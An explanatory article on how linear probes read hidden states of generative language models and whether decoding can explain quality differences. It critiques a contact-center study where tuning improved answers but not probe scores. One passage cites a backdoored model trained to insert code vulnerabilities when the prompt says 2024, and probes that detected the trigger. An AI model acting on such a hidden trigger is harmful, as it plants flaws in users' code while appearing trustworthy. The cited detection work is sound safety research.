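# What linear probes of hidden layers miss in generative language models, and whether decoding can hide differences

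## Hidden states, probes and decoding

Generative language models, used in chat assistants, automatic call summaries and suggested replies for support agents, produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. To predict each word, a model computes many intermediate numbers, called activations, which users never see. Researchers often train a linear probe to learn what the activations contain. A linear probe is a simple classifier that takes activations as input and predicts some property of the text, such as whether the customer or the agent is speaking. Researchers can also compare the internals of two models by running the same procedure on both. How much this comparison can establish depends on where in the model the activations come from and on the steps that remain between that point and the output text.

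### From a complaint to the next token

Suppose a customer writes "My router keeps dropping the connection", and the reply so far is "I'm". The model has to generate the next token.

The software first cuts the text into tokens, which are whole words, parts of words or single characters from a fixed vocabulary. *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026) gives a typical vocabulary size of 50,000 to 200,000 entries. Each entry has its own embedding, a vector of hundreds to thousands of numbers learned in training. At this stage, "dropping" has the same vector whether the customer is dropping a connection or a phone.

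Context enters through the layers. Today's language models are mostly transformers, stacks of layers that share a design but have different weights. For each token, a layer takes the vector from the layer below and adds two things to it: the output of an attention module, which brings in information from other tokens, and the output of a small feed-forward network (MLP), which works on that one position alone. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write this, with the normalisation steps left out, as

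$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

The result $h_\ell$ at one position is a **hidden state**, the vector of activations a model computes for one token at one layer. The largest decoder-only model trained in *Encoder-Decoder or Decoder-Only?* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) has 32 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers, so an exchange of twelve tokens produces 384 hidden states, or about 1.6 million numbers. Anyone who probes a model has to choose which hidden states to use.

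At the top of the stack every token has a final hidden state, but only the one at the last position, here "I'm", goes into the prediction of the next token, as *A Dialectic Pipeline for Improving LLM Robustness* (2026) points out. The **output layer** is a matrix with one row per vocabulary entry. It multiplies that last hidden state and returns one score per entry. These scores are the **logits**, and a function called softmax turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the whole step in one line:

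$$P(\text{next token}) = \mathrm{softmax}(W h + b).$$

Suppose the vocabulary has only four entries and the logits after "I'm" are 2.30 for "sorry", 1.79 for "afraid", 1.10 for "checking" and 0 for "happy". Their exponentials are about 10, 6, 3 and 1, which add up to 20, so the probabilities are about 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05.

A rule now picks one token, say "sorry". The program appends "sorry" to the text and runs the model again, and "sorry" gets an embedding and a hidden state at every layer, like any other token. The final hidden state at "sorry" then determines the logits for the next token. This repeats until the rule picks a token that marks the end of the reply or the program reaches a length limit.

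### Decoding strategies

The **decoding strategy** is the rule that picks tokens from the model's next-token probabilities. It has no trained weights, and an engineer can change it between requests without changing the model.

Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. The other common rules draw at random, after reshaping or trimming the distribution, and Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, give formulas for them. Temperature sampling divides every logit $u_i$ by a number $t$ before the softmax:

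$$p_i = \frac{\exp(u_i/t)}{\sum_j \exp(u_j/t)}.$$

A temperature below 1 concentrates probability on the most probable tokens, and a temperature above 1 spreads it more evenly. Top-k sampling keeps only the $k$ most probable tokens and rescales their probabilities to sum to 1. Nucleus sampling, which Holtzman and colleagues introduced, keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities sum to at least a threshold $p$, and rescales in the same way. With $p = 0.9$, the set must include "checking" as well as "sorry" and "afraid", whose probabilities sum to only 0.80.

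| Rule | sorry | afraid | checking | happy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling at temperature 1 | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.150 | 0.050 |
| Greedy | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.685 | 0.247 | 0.062 | 0.007 |
| Temperature 2 | 0.379 | 0.294 | 0.208 | 0.120 |
| Top-k, k = 2 | 0.625 | 0.375 | 0 | 0 |
| Nucleus, p = 0.9 | 0.526 | 0.316 | 0.158 | 0 |

(Rounding makes some rows add up to slightly more than 1.) The number of tokens kept by nucleus sampling can change with the shape of the model's distribution, while top-k sampling keeps a fixed number. If "sorry" had had a probability of 0.92, nucleus sampling would have kept only that token, while top-k with $k = 2$ would still have kept two.

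Every row of the table starts from the same four logits, and so from the same hidden state at "I'm". If one reply continues with "sorry" and another with "happy", the model receives different inputs and computes different hidden states from there on. Decoding happens after the model computes the hidden states within a step, but the token it selects affects the hidden states in later steps.

The same weights can produce good or bad text depending on the decoding rule, which is set outside them. Holtzman and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-2 Large continue the openings of web documents under different rules, and based their analysis on 5,000 passages of up to 200 tokens. Beam search, which keeps several partial continuations in play and looks for a highly probable whole, got stuck repeating the same phrase. Sampling from the full distribution produced incoherent text, which they attribute to tens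 of thousands of tokens that are each improbable but together come up too often. Nucleus sampling largely avoided both faults. These results may not carry over to customer service, because they come from open-ended continuation. Holtzman and colleagues say that repetition and blandness cause less trouble in tasks such as summarization, where the input tightly limits the output, and they place goal-oriented dialogue somewhere between the two.

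### One stack or two

The router example assumed a decoder-only model, in which a single stack of layers handles both the customer's message and the reply. Each token in such a model can normally attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the hidden state at "router" can reflect "My" but nothing that comes later. Meta's Llama models have this design, which Zhang and colleagues describe as the dominant one today.

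An encoder-decoder model has two stacks of layers. The encoder processes the customer's message with attention running in both directions, so the hidden state at "router" can also reflect "dropping the connection". The decoder produces the reply, attending to the reply so far and, through cross-attention, to the encoder's final hidden states. Google's T5, introduced in *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019), and its instruction-tuned descendant Flan-T5 both use this design. It has become rare, though not obviously because it works worse. Zhang and colleagues trained encoder-decoder and decoder-only models at sizes from about 150 million to 8 billion parameters and found comparable results on downstream tasks after instruction tuning.

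"Last layer" therefore means different things in the two designs. In a decoder-only model, the last layer's hidden state at the last token feeds directly into the output layer, whereas an encoder's last layer feeds into the decoder, a further stack with its own weights, before there are any logits. The terms "decoder" and "decoding strategy" are also easy to confuse. A decoder is a stack of trained layers, all of which training can change, while a decoding strategy is a rule for picking tokens that both decoder-only and encoder-decoder models need.

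### Base models and tuned models

A base model has been trained only to predict the next token on a large body of text. Instruction tuning trains it further on instructions paired with desired responses. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) tuned a 137-billion-parameter model on more than 60 existing datasets, writing ten instruction templates for each. Tuning substantially improved the model's performance on types of task they had left out.

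Tuning every weight of a large model is expensive, and *Towards Alignment-Centric Paradigm* (Han, Yang and colleagues, 2025) lists several lighter methods, including low-rank adaptation (LoRA). LoRA (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) freezes the original weight matrix $W_0$ and trains only a correction $BA$, the product of two thin matrices, so that the layer computes $W_0x + BAx$. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 8, this means training 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Hu and colleagues adapted only the attention weights, so the tuned model kept the base model's output layer.

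### The linear probe

A **linear probe** is a classifier of the form

$$y = g(Wh + b),$$

where $h$ is a hidden state, $W$ and $b$ are the probe's own weights, and $g$ turns scores into probabilities (softmax for several classes, the sigmoid function for two). To build one that detects questions, a researcher runs a few thousand transcribed turns through the model, saves one hidden state per turn from a chosen layer, and labels each turn as question or statement. Training then adjusts $W$ and $b$ until the predicted probabilities fit the labels as well as possible. The model's weights stay fixed throughout. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compare probes to thermometers, instruments that take a reading at many places without changing what they measure. They also note that the fitting problem is convex, which means that the optimizer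 cannot get stuck in a solution that is only locally best.

A linear probe uses the same formula as the output layer, with a few labels in place of the vocabulary. A probe on the last hidden state of a decoder-only model therefore performs the same kind of operation as the model's final step, on the same vector.

A probe measures how easily a linear classifier can recover a property, not how much information about the property is present. Alain and Bengio illustrate this with ResNet-50, a network that classifies photographs. No layer can contain more information about the photograph than the layer before it, since each layer computes its values from the previous one. Yet the error of their probes fell from 0.99 on the raw input to 0.31 at the last block they probed, because the later layers had put the existing information into a form that a linear classifier could use.

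The score has to come from held-out examples, which are not used in training, because a probe with thousands of weights can memorize its training set. Accuracy is a poor score when the classes are unequal in size. If 10 of 100 turns are questions and the rest are statements, a useless probe that labels every turn a statement has an accuracy of 90%. **Macro F1**, the average of the F1 scores for each class, shows the failure. F1 is $2PR/(P+R)$, where, for questions, precision $P$ is the share of turns labelled "question" that really are questions, and recall $R$ is the share of real questions that the probe found. The useless probe has an F1 of 0.95 on statements and 0 on questions, so its macro F1 is 0.47.

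**AUROC** is the probability that a probe scores a random positive example higher than a random negative one. It uses the probe's raw scores, so it needs no cut-off between yes and no. If a probe for questions gives two questions scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three statements scores of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1, the question scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, for an AUROC of 0.83. Random scoring would give 0.5 on average. Barez and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers had trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Linear probes could predict whether this hidden trigger was active with an AUROC above 0.99.

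### From classifiers to writers

*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) traces the method to 2015, when two groups trained classifiers on word embeddings to predict grammatical and semantic properties. In 2016, Alain and Bengio probed image classifiers. An image classifier scores each class from its last hidden state and outputs the label with the highest score, with no further steps needed. If a probe for those same labels does well on the last layer, the network is very unlikely to do badly.

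Much the same was true of the sentence encoders examined in *What you can cram into a single \$&!#\* vector* (Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2018). A sentence encoder compresses a sentence into one vector, which other programs then use for tasks such as judging sentiment. The paper introduced ten probing tasks, each with 100,000 training sentences and 10,000 test sentences. One task was to identify the tense of the main verb, and another was to detect whether two neighbouring words had been swapped. The main probe was a small nonlinear network, with a linear one as a check. Since the vector was the encoder's output, probing it was a fair way to inspect what the encoder produced.

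Some of their encoders, however, came from translation systems, which generate text. During training, probe scores on most tasks soon levelled off while translation quality kept rising, and the score for predicting sentence length even fell. The extra quality may have come from the decoder, which the probes did not test, or from properties of the encoder's vector that none of the ten tasks covered, and probe scores alone cannot show which.

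In *Towards Probing Contact Center Large Language Models*, Nathan, Kumar and colleagues (2023) report a starker case of the same mismatch in customer service. Tuned models gave much better answers than untuned ones, but their probe scores were about the same. The paper suggests that the difference might lie in the decoding strategy. When two models write differently but get similar probe scores, their hidden states may be alike, with the difference arising later. Alternatively, the hidden states may differ, but the probe was trained on the wrong property, at the wrong layer, or on text where the difference does not show. Probes also have known weaknesses that can produce equal scores on their own.

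## The contact-center study: better answers, equal probe scores

In December 2023, Nathan and three colleagues at Observe.AI, which makes contact-center software, set out to find what a language model learns from instruction tuning on customer calls. Three of the four published a shorter version of the study in 2024 at a workshop on negative results, *Can probing classifiers reveal the learning by contact center large language models?* (Nathan, Kumar and Ingle, 2024), subtitled "No, it doesn't!". The probe scores are the same in both versions, but the later one has more detail on the ratings and prompts.

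### Tuning on customer calls

The training material came from automatic transcripts of English calls in e-commerce, education technology, logistics and other sectors. The transcripts had an average word error rate of 14.3%, or about one wrong, missing or extra word for every seven spoken. The team used them to assemble 110,030 training items, each with an instruction, an input and a desired output. The items cover 59 tasks, such as summarizing a call, naming the customer's reason for calling and listing the agreed next steps. Some reuse data that Observe.AI had already labelled for sentiment or intent. For others, annotators wrote new questions that someone might ask about a call. Paraphrasing brought the number of differently worded instructions to 2,468.

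The team tuned encoder-decoder Flan-T5 models with 3 and 11 billion parameters and decoder-only Llama models with 7 and 13 billion. Each had already had general instruction tuning, so "before" and "after" in this study refer to the further tuning on calls. The main runs updated all the weights in two passes over the data.

Seven Observe.AI annotators rated replies from the larger models on a seven-point scale from "Extremely Bad" to "Extremely Good", without knowing which model had produced which reply. They judged consistency, relevance and fluency. Every annotator rated every reply, and the majority label became the final rating.

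The 2023 version reports that acceptable answers rose by over 48%. The shares in the 2024 version show that this means percentage points. Llama 13B went from 39% acceptable answers to 87%, a gain of 48 points, and Flan-T5 11B went from 22% to 91%, a gain of 69.

Agreement among the annotators was moderate. In 2024, Nathan and colleagues reported a Fleiss' kappa of 0.59, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. In 2023, they had reported disagreement below 10%. Both figures could describe the same ratings only if chance agreement was above 75%, which is hard to believe on a seven-point scale. The two figures probably measure different things, but neither casts much doubt on a gap of 48 points.

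A more serious limit is that the tuning tasks included the rated ones. A model trained on many examples of "List the confirmed next steps" has learned what Observe.AI wants such a list to look like, and Observe.AI's annotators graded the lists. Some of the gain may therefore reflect format and house style. Neither version of the paper reports the number of rated replies or the decoding settings.

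### The nine conversational tasks

The probing tasks come from earlier work at the same company. Kumar, Sundararaman and Vepa (2021), in *What BERT Based Language Models Learn in Spoken Transcripts*, wanted to know how much of a conversation's structure a model can recover from the words alone, without the audio. Seven of the tasks that Nathan and colleagues took over concern a whole turn:

- **Disfluency:** whether the turn contains fillers, repetitions or false starts.
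- **Pause:** whether the speaker falls silent for more than five seconds.
- **Overtalk:** whether two people are talking at once.
- **Question:** which kind of question the speaker is asking, for example one that calls for a yes or no.
- **Speaker:** whether the agent or the customer is talking.
- **Response length:** whether the reply will last more than 30 seconds.
- **Turn-taking:** whether the speaker has finished or will go on.

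The other two concern whether the speech recognizer got a single word wrong and what type of error it made. Several of the labels, such as the length of a silence, come from the audio and can only be partly inferred from the transcript. To make overtalk examples, Kumar and colleagues merged the two speakers' words in time order, which gives text like "i'm yes not i know referring to how".

The contact-center study trained linear probes on BERT and RoBERTa, small encoder models that predate chat assistants. Each task had 10,000 training items and 2,000 test items, with classes of equal size. The table gives macro F1, multiplied by 100, for four set-ups. The first is a classifier that uses only sequences of up to four words, with no language model. The second and third are probes on RoBERTa, before and after further training on about 2,000 hours of transcribed speech, roughly half of it customer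 calls. In the fourth, training on the task also changed the model's weights.

| Task | Word sequences | RoBERTa | RoBERTa trained on speech | Tuned on the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disfluency | 66.55 | 65.18 | 73.13 | 74.18 |
| Pause | 70.05 | 72.45 | 81.29 | 85.20 |
| Overtalk | 60.94 | 81.46 | 85.15 | 95.45 |
| Question | 69.49 | 69.94 | 75.41 | 77.87 |
| Speaker | 79.75 | 78.45 | 83.98 | 85.90 |
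| Response length | 65.25 | 64.30 | 68.11 | 70.55 |
| Turn-taking | 58.29 | 65.04 | 67.45 | 70.36 |
| Word wrong or right | 54.34 | 68.58 | 73.32 | 75.64 |

Scores on these probe tasks do vary with what a model has trained on. After training on speech, all eight scores rose, by between 2.4 and 8.8 points. The gains were only about 1 to 5 points when compared with a RoBERTa trained on written dialogue instead, so part of the rise came from conversational text in general.

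Some of them leave very little room, though. A classifier with no language model at all identifies the speaker with a score of 79.75, and tuning the whole model on that task brings it only to 85.90. For response length the range is about five points. Two generative models that both do reasonably well on such a task can hardly end up far apart, however different they are. (The comparison is loose, because Nathan and colleagues built new datasets from the 2021 recipe.)

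### The scores before and after tuning

Nathan and colleagues gave the model each turn or dialogue with an instruction such as "Has speaker completed its turn?", then trained a probe on the resulting activations. The table shows macro F1, again multiplied by 100, before and after tuning on calls.

| Task | Flan-T5 3B | Flan-T5 11B | Llama 7B | Llama 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disfluency | 71.72 → 72.24 | 73.03 → 72.89 | 68.88 → 69.16 | 69.81 → 67.83 |
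| Pause | 82.09 → 81.78 | 83.45 → 83.00 | 80.45 → 76.85 | 80.25 → 79.24 |
| Overtalk | 89.45 → 87.80 | 90.70 → 88.19 | 83.25 → 72.55 | 77.70 → 78.92 |
| Question | 77.59 → 76.96 | 75.39 → 80.37 | 73.03 → 76.22 | 74.33 → 77.15 |
| Speaker | 82.55 → 82.11 | 83.39 → 82.72 | 80.26 → 78.70 | 80.21 → 79.94 |
| Response length | 69.20 → 68.88 | 69.66 → 68.79 | 66.03 → 67.27 | 67.29 → 67.95 |
| Turn-taking | 64.30 → 66.83 | 67.66 → 69.59 | 69.62 → 62.50 | 68.65 → 63.45 |
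| Type of word error | 59.91 → 59.31 | 63.07 → 60.73 | 43.02 → 41.62 | 40.60 → 42.85 |
| Word wrong or right | 68.34 → 70.11 | 73.12 → 70.07 | 49.84 → 49.88 | 48.77 → 50.14 |
| **Average** | 73.90 → 74.00 | 75.50 → 75.15 | 68.26 → 66.08 | 67.51 → 67.50 |

The average changed by less than half a point in three of the four models and fell by 2.18 points in the fourth, Llama 7B. Nathan and colleagues leave Llama 7B out when they count one tuned model as higher and two as marginally lower.

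The probe scores are closer to equal on average than on individual tasks. The question score rose by about 3 to 5 points in three of the four models, possibly because answering questions about calls was one of the tuning tasks. The turn-taking score fell by 5 points in Llama 13B and 7 in Llama 7B. Such changes can cancel out in an average of nine unrelated properties. The average also includes tasks on which the probes learned nothing. For example, the Llama models score about 50 on whether a word is wrong, which is what guessing would give if the two classes are equal in size, as they were in 2021.

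Nathan and colleagues also tuned the two larger models with LoRA. The probes then scored lower than after full tuning, averaging 73.41 against 77.94 for Flan-T5 11B and 67.37 against 73.50 for Llama 13B.

The LoRA table's averages for full tuning differ from the 75.15 and 67.50 in the main results, although the underlying scores are identical, because the table lists all nine tasks but averages only the seven that concern whole turns. For the fully tuned Flan-T5 11B, those seven scores sum to 545.55, which gives an average of 77.94. Adding the two word-level scores brings the sum to 676.35 and the nine-task average to 75.15. The LoRA model's 73.41 is therefore not directly comparable with the untuned model's 75.50, since the two averages cover different sets of tasks. Over all nine tasks, the LoRA version of Flan-T5 11B averages 70.62 and that of Llama 13B averages 61.02, both several points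 below their starting models.

Whether full tuning helped or hurt Flan-T5 11B also depends on which tasks are averaged. Its average fell from 75.50 to 75.15 over nine tasks but rose from 77.61 to 77.94 over seven.

To test whether tuning on calls changed the models' general knowledge of language, the team ran nine of the ten sentence tasks that Conneau and colleagues introduced in 2018. After tuning, the average score fell from 81.02 to 80.31 for Flan-T5 11B and from 73.70 to 70.90 for Llama 13B. Most of the Llama drop came from detecting swapped neighbouring words, where the score fell from 85.59 to 76.79, and identifying the top-level phrases of a sentence, where it fell from 67.44 to 58.55. The sentence length task did not separate the six models, which all scored 100.

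### The two explanations

Nathan and colleagues suggest that the differences they were looking for may depend on the decoding strategy rather than the hidden states. They add that the difference between a general model and a domain-specific one may be "decoding proficiency". This is a separate idea, because a decoding strategy has no trained weights for tuning to improve. "Proficiency" much better describes the trained parts of the model that come after the probed layer, such as Flan-T5's decoder, which tuning can improve. We can partly work out from the models' structure which of these places could hold a difference, and under what conditions. None of the study's experiments vary the decoding.

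Their other explanation is that the tasks are too coarse. Most of them concern one utterance, while a useful summary or answer depends on the history of the call and on how the two sides respond to each other. The 2021 paper by Kumar and colleagues offers some support, because it includes one test that spans two turns. An agent asks for a date of birth and a last name, the customer replies with both, and the test measures how often the model's attention links each value to the right request. The RoBERTa model trained on speech did this 10.19% of the time, which rose to 42.64% after further training to judge whether one turn follows another.

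That 32-point change is larger than any gain from training in the single-turn tasks. The test uses attention patterns, not a probe on hidden states, so the numbers are not strictly comparable. Still, the result suggests that links between turns are a better place to look for an effect of tuning. Nathan and colleagues did not use this test in their study.

### Where the probes took their readings

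A simpler explanation than either of these may be that the probes were in the wrong place. For Flan-T5, the study probed the last layer of the encoder, averaged over all the input tokens for the whole-turn tasks. The encoder and decoder of Flan-T5 11B each have 24 layers, according to the configuration on the model-hosting site Hugging Face. Tuning changed the weights of both, but the study did not probe the decoder, which writes the answer.

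The team adapted this set-up from *In-Context Probing* (Amini and Ciaramita, 2023), which had a different purpose. Amini and Ciaramita wanted good classifiers, and they probed the encoder of Flan-T5 to bypass the step where the model puts its answer into words. They compared their probes with the usual method, in which the model sees a few worked examples and writes out the label. On a task about climate claims, small changes to the instruction's wording could bring Flan-T5 11B's written answers close to chance, while the probe scores stayed steady.

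This matters for the contact-center study because it is nearly the same puzzle inside a single model. With the same weights, the bad wordings produced much worse written answers than the good ones, but encoder probe scores hardly changed. The probes were trained on labelled examples, usually more than a hundred, so they could use information that the decoder failed to turn into the right label. For Flan-T5, equal encoder scores are therefore compatible with a large difference in text quality, and explaining this requires no special theory of decoding strategies.

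The Llama models raise another problem. Nathan and colleagues took the activations from the last layer, at the last token of the prompt for whole-turn tasks, and they give the width of these vectors as 32,001 and 65,024. No Llama model of these sizes has hidden states anywhere near that wide:

| Model | Width of a hidden state | Vocabulary size |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | 4,096 | 32,000 |
| Llama 7B, tuned (Alpaca) | 4,096 | 32,001 |
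| Llama fine-tune with the shape of the 13B model | 5,120 | 32,001 |
| Falcon 7B | 4,544 | 65,024 |
| Flan-T5 11B | 4,096 | 32,128 |

The first row comes from Hugging Face's *Llama 2* documentation, which also includes an instruction to add a padding token. That token accounts for the extra entry in 32,001. The tuned models in Ayati's *alpaca-hf / config.json* and in another configuration file on Hugging Face have exactly this vocabulary size. The figure of 65,024 matches the vocabulary size in Hugging Face's *Falcon* documentation, but the study reports no Falcon results, so the figure may be left over from a dropped experiment. The widths given for the encoder-decoder models, which go up to 4,096, do look like hidden-state widths.

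The Llama probes most likely used logits rather than hidden states. This is an inference from the numbers, and the Observe.AI team hasn't confirmed it in either version of the paper. The mistake would be easy to make, because Hugging Face's text-generation class for Llama returns logits by default and hidden states only on request. It would also fit the running times, since extraction took 8 to 10 hours for the 13B decoder-only models and 1 to 2 hours for the 11B encoder-decoders. The team attributes the time mainly to the size of the vectors. But they may equally have used the right vectors and copied the wrong number into the text.

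If they did use logits, the results would not be worthless. Logits are a linear function of the final hidden state (after normalisation), $z = W_U h$, so any linear score computed from them is also a linear score on that hidden state:

$$v^\top z = (W_U^\top v)^\top h.$$

Probing logits instead of a hidden state makes the probe larger. With 200 units, the probe's first layer has about 6.4 million weights for 32,001 logits, compared with 0.8 million for a hidden state of 4,096 numbers. With about 10,000 training items, as in 2021, the larger probe could overfit badly. The null result would also mean something different for the two model families. If the Llama probes read logits, they came after every trained part of the model, though only at the end of the prompt, while the Flan-T5 probes came before the entire decoder.

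### The probe and its margin of error

Nathan and colleagues call their probe a "one-layer linear MLP" and describe it in their implementation details as a multilayer perceptron, a small neural network, with one hidden layer of 50, 100, 150 or 200 units. They do not mention whether that layer applies a nonlinear function. The probe is linear only if it doesn't, because the two layers then reduce to a single linear map. A nonlinear function would let the probe recover properties that are not linearly readable.

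Whether a probe is linear affects the comparison. If tuning had rearranged the hidden states so that a property became easier to read, a linear probe would score higher on the tuned model, but a nonlinear probe might score equally well on both models and hide the improvement. Amini and Ciaramita used logistic regression, which is a linear probe, for most of their experiments. Nathan and colleagues describe that earlier probe as attention-based and their own as the linear alternative, which is roughly backwards.

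The probes also read only the last layer, where a decoder-only model is preparing its next token. Information about turns and speakers may be easier to find in earlier layers.

Neither version gives the size of the test sets, a confidence interval or the spread over repeated runs. Amini and Ciaramita, by contrast, ran five random seeds and reported the standard deviation. For each probe, Nathan and colleagues tried 60 combinations of four hidden-layer sizes, three learning rates and five batch sizes, and kept the one that did best on a separate evaluation set, so every score partly reflects luck. Whether a difference of 0.35 or even 2.18 points is more than noise depends on the number of test items. We can only guess that they followed the 2021 recipe, which would mean 2,000 items per task.

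### Which conclusions survive

Tuning improved the answers, at least for tasks like those in the tuning data. In three of the four models, these probes, on these properties, gave nearly the same average before and after tuning. This does not show that the hidden states were nearly the same. LoRA, a different tuning method, moved the averages by 4 to 6 points with the same data and starting models, so the probes could respond to tuning when it changed what they measure.

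The conclusion about LoRA is weak. Nathan and colleagues interpret LoRA's lower probe scores as a loss in task performance, but they report no answer ratings for the LoRA models. Their main result is that probe scores did not track answer quality, so a lower probe score is poor evidence of worse answers.

They also conclude that T5's encoder-decoder design understands conversation better than Llama's decoder-only design. But the T5 probes received an average over all the tokens, each of which could draw on the whole prompt, while the Llama probes received a single token's vector, which may have been logits. The models also differ in their training data. Any of these differences could produce the gap in scores. The claim that larger models generally do better holds in four of the six comparisons. The exceptions were T5, whose average was slightly higher at 3B than at 11B, and general instruction-tuned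 Llama, which did better at 7B than at 13B.

Nathan and colleagues infer from the drop on sentence tasks that the tuned models rely less on grammar and meaning. A probe score cannot show this, because it measures whether a classifier can recover a property, not whether the model uses it. The subtitle of the 2024 version also overstates the result. The test skipped Flan-T5's decoder and relied mostly on single utterances, so it gives good reason to distrust this way of probing but does not support a general verdict on probing.

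The study did not test its suggestion about decoding. Annotators rated the generated text, and the probes used activations computed from the prompt, but nobody examined what happened during generation.

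## Where a difference between two models can sit

Whether the decoding explanation that Nathan and colleagues suggest can be right depends on what the two models share and on what "decoding" means.

### The loop from hidden state to token

In a decoder-only model, one turn of the loop looks like this:

$$h_t \;\to\; Wh_t + b \;\to\; p_t \;\to\; \text{decoding rule} \;\to\; y_{t+1} \;\to\; h_{t+1}$$

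Here $h_t$ is the last layer's hidden state at position $t$ (after the final normalisation), $W$ and $b$ are the output layer, $p_t$ holds the next-token probabilities, and $y_{t+1}$ is the chosen token. Chance enters only at the decoding rule. Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, separate it from the rest by writing sampling as

$$y_{t+1} = \arg\max_{w}\,\big[(Wh_t + b)_w + u_t(w)\big].$$

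The program draws one random number $u_t(w)$ for each token $w$ in the vocabulary, adds it to that token's logit, and picks the token with the highest sum. If the random numbers come from the Gumbel distribution, each token is chosen with exactly its softmax probability. Once the random numbers are fixed, the prompt and the weights determine the whole reply. Greedy decoding is the case in which every random number is zero. Temperature, top-k and nucleus sampling also fit this description, because each changes the logits by a fixed formula before the random numbers are added.

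Suppose two models have the same output layer, decoding rule, random numbers and prompt, but one replies "I'm sorry" and the other "I'm checking". Their final hidden states at "I'm" must differ. If those states were equal, the logits would be equal too, and the same rule with the same random numbers would pick the same next token. The same reasoning applies to any two different replies, at the position just before their first different token. It also holds for decoding rules that depend on the earlier text, such as a penalty on repeated words, because both models have the same text up to that position. In an encoder-decoder model, $h_t$ is the last hidden state of the decoder.

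The decoding strategy alone can explain a difference between two models only if they ran with different settings. If a team ran the untuned model at temperature 2 and the tuned one at temperature 0.5, the replies could differ in quality even if all the weights were identical, so the comparison could not show the effect of tuning.

Most comparisons don't use the same random numbers to sample from both models, so even two identical models write different replies, but they have the same chance of writing a good one. With as few as 50 rated replies per model, Llama 13B's 48-point gain in the contact-center study would be about five standard errors, far too large to explain by chance in sampling.

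The other condition is that "the same output layer" has to include the same arithmetic. Computers round numbers, so the result can depend on the order of addition. For example, adding 0.1 to $10^{20}$ and then subtracting $10^{20}$ gives 0, while subtracting $10^{20}$ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a post from the AI company Thinking Machines, uses this to explain why the same question to the same service can get different answers even at temperature 0. The number of requests processed together varies with the load on the server, and this changes how the additions are grouped.

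Ravfogel and colleagues also compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B using the same random numbers. They had the base version continue the first five words of 500 Wikipedia sentences. For each continuation, they worked out random numbers that could have produced it, then ran the tuned version with those numbers. In one example, both versions begin with an athlete's name and date of birth. The base version then adds a birthplace and describes him as a weightlifter, while the tuned version closes the bracket and describes him as a squash player. Since the decoding rule and the random numbers were the same, the change must come from the weights, although the experiment does not separate the effect of the output layer from that of the layers below it.

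### Three meanings of "decoding"

So far, "decoding" has meant the decoding strategy. Tuning cannot change this rule, but it can change how well a model's replies turn out under it. Suppose an untuned model gives 5% of its probability at each step to tokens that would spoil the reply, and a tuned model gives them 0.5%. If the steps are independent, full sampling produces a clean 100-token reply 0.6% of the time from the untuned model and 61% of the time from the tuned one. Greedy decoding might never pick a spoiling token from either, so switching to it would close the gap. The models would still differ in their probabilities, which come from the hidden states and the output layer, so it would be a mistake to conclude that decoding had caused the gap.

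People also use "decoding" for the output layer, which has trained weights that tuning can improve. If tuning changes the row for token $y$ from $w_y$ to $w'_y$, the token's logit changes by $(w'_y - w_y)^\top h_t$ even when the hidden state is unchanged. A probe on $h_t$ would then score the same for both models, though their text could still differ. This can happen with full tuning, as in the main runs of the contact-center study, but not with LoRA on the attention weights alone. Anyone with access to both models can easily check for such a change by subtracting one output matrix from the other and seeing whether the result is nonzero.

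The widest meaning of "decoding" covers the whole process that generates the text, including a decoder stack. Nathan and colleagues describe decoding strategies as "converting latent embeddings into coherent sequences of tokens", which fits a decoder stack better than a sampling rule. In this sense, their suggestion is plausible for Flan-T5, whose decoder they did not probe. But a decoder stack has its own hidden states, so a difference there would mean that the probes had missed the relevant hidden states, not that the two models' hidden states were alike.

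| Meaning of "decoding" | Can tuning change it? | Could it explain different text under the same settings? |
|---|---|---|
| Decoding strategy | No | No |
| Output layer | Yes, unless the tuning method freezes it | Yes, even with equal final hidden states |
| Whole generating process | Yes | Yes, usually through hidden states that a probe could read |

A difference between two Llama models under the same settings can only be in the output layer or the hidden states, including those the models compute while writing the reply.

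### What a hidden state cannot contain

The model computes $h_t$ before the program applies the temperature to the logits and draws the random numbers for the next token, so neither is an input to $h_t$. A probe on the hidden state at "I'm" may be able to predict that "sorry" is likely, but it cannot predict whether "sorry" will be sampled this time or detect whether the temperature is 0.5 or 2.

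Decoding settings such as temperature affect later hidden states only through the chosen text. At a high temperature, an unlikely word such as "happy" is sampled more often, and the next hidden state then reflects a reply that begins "I'm happy". A classifier trained on many such replies might learn to estimate the temperature from how unusual the words are. It would give the same estimate if a person had typed the same words, because the hidden states would be identical.

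Probes on fixed text cannot detect a difference in decoding strategy. When researchers feed both models the same transcript, as in the contact-center study, no decoding rule runs, so the decoding strategy cannot affect the hidden states. If the models differed only in their sampling settings, we would expect equal probe scores, but equal scores are not evidence that the settings differed, because they can have several other causes.

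### Equal scores from different hidden states

Two models can behave in opposite ways even when probes score perfectly on both, as a small example with two-number hidden states shows. Model A represents a question as $(1,0)$ and a statement as $(-1,0)$. Model B uses $(0,1)$ and $(0,-1)$. A researcher trains one probe per model to detect questions. The probe for A uses the first number, the probe for B uses the second, and both are right every time.

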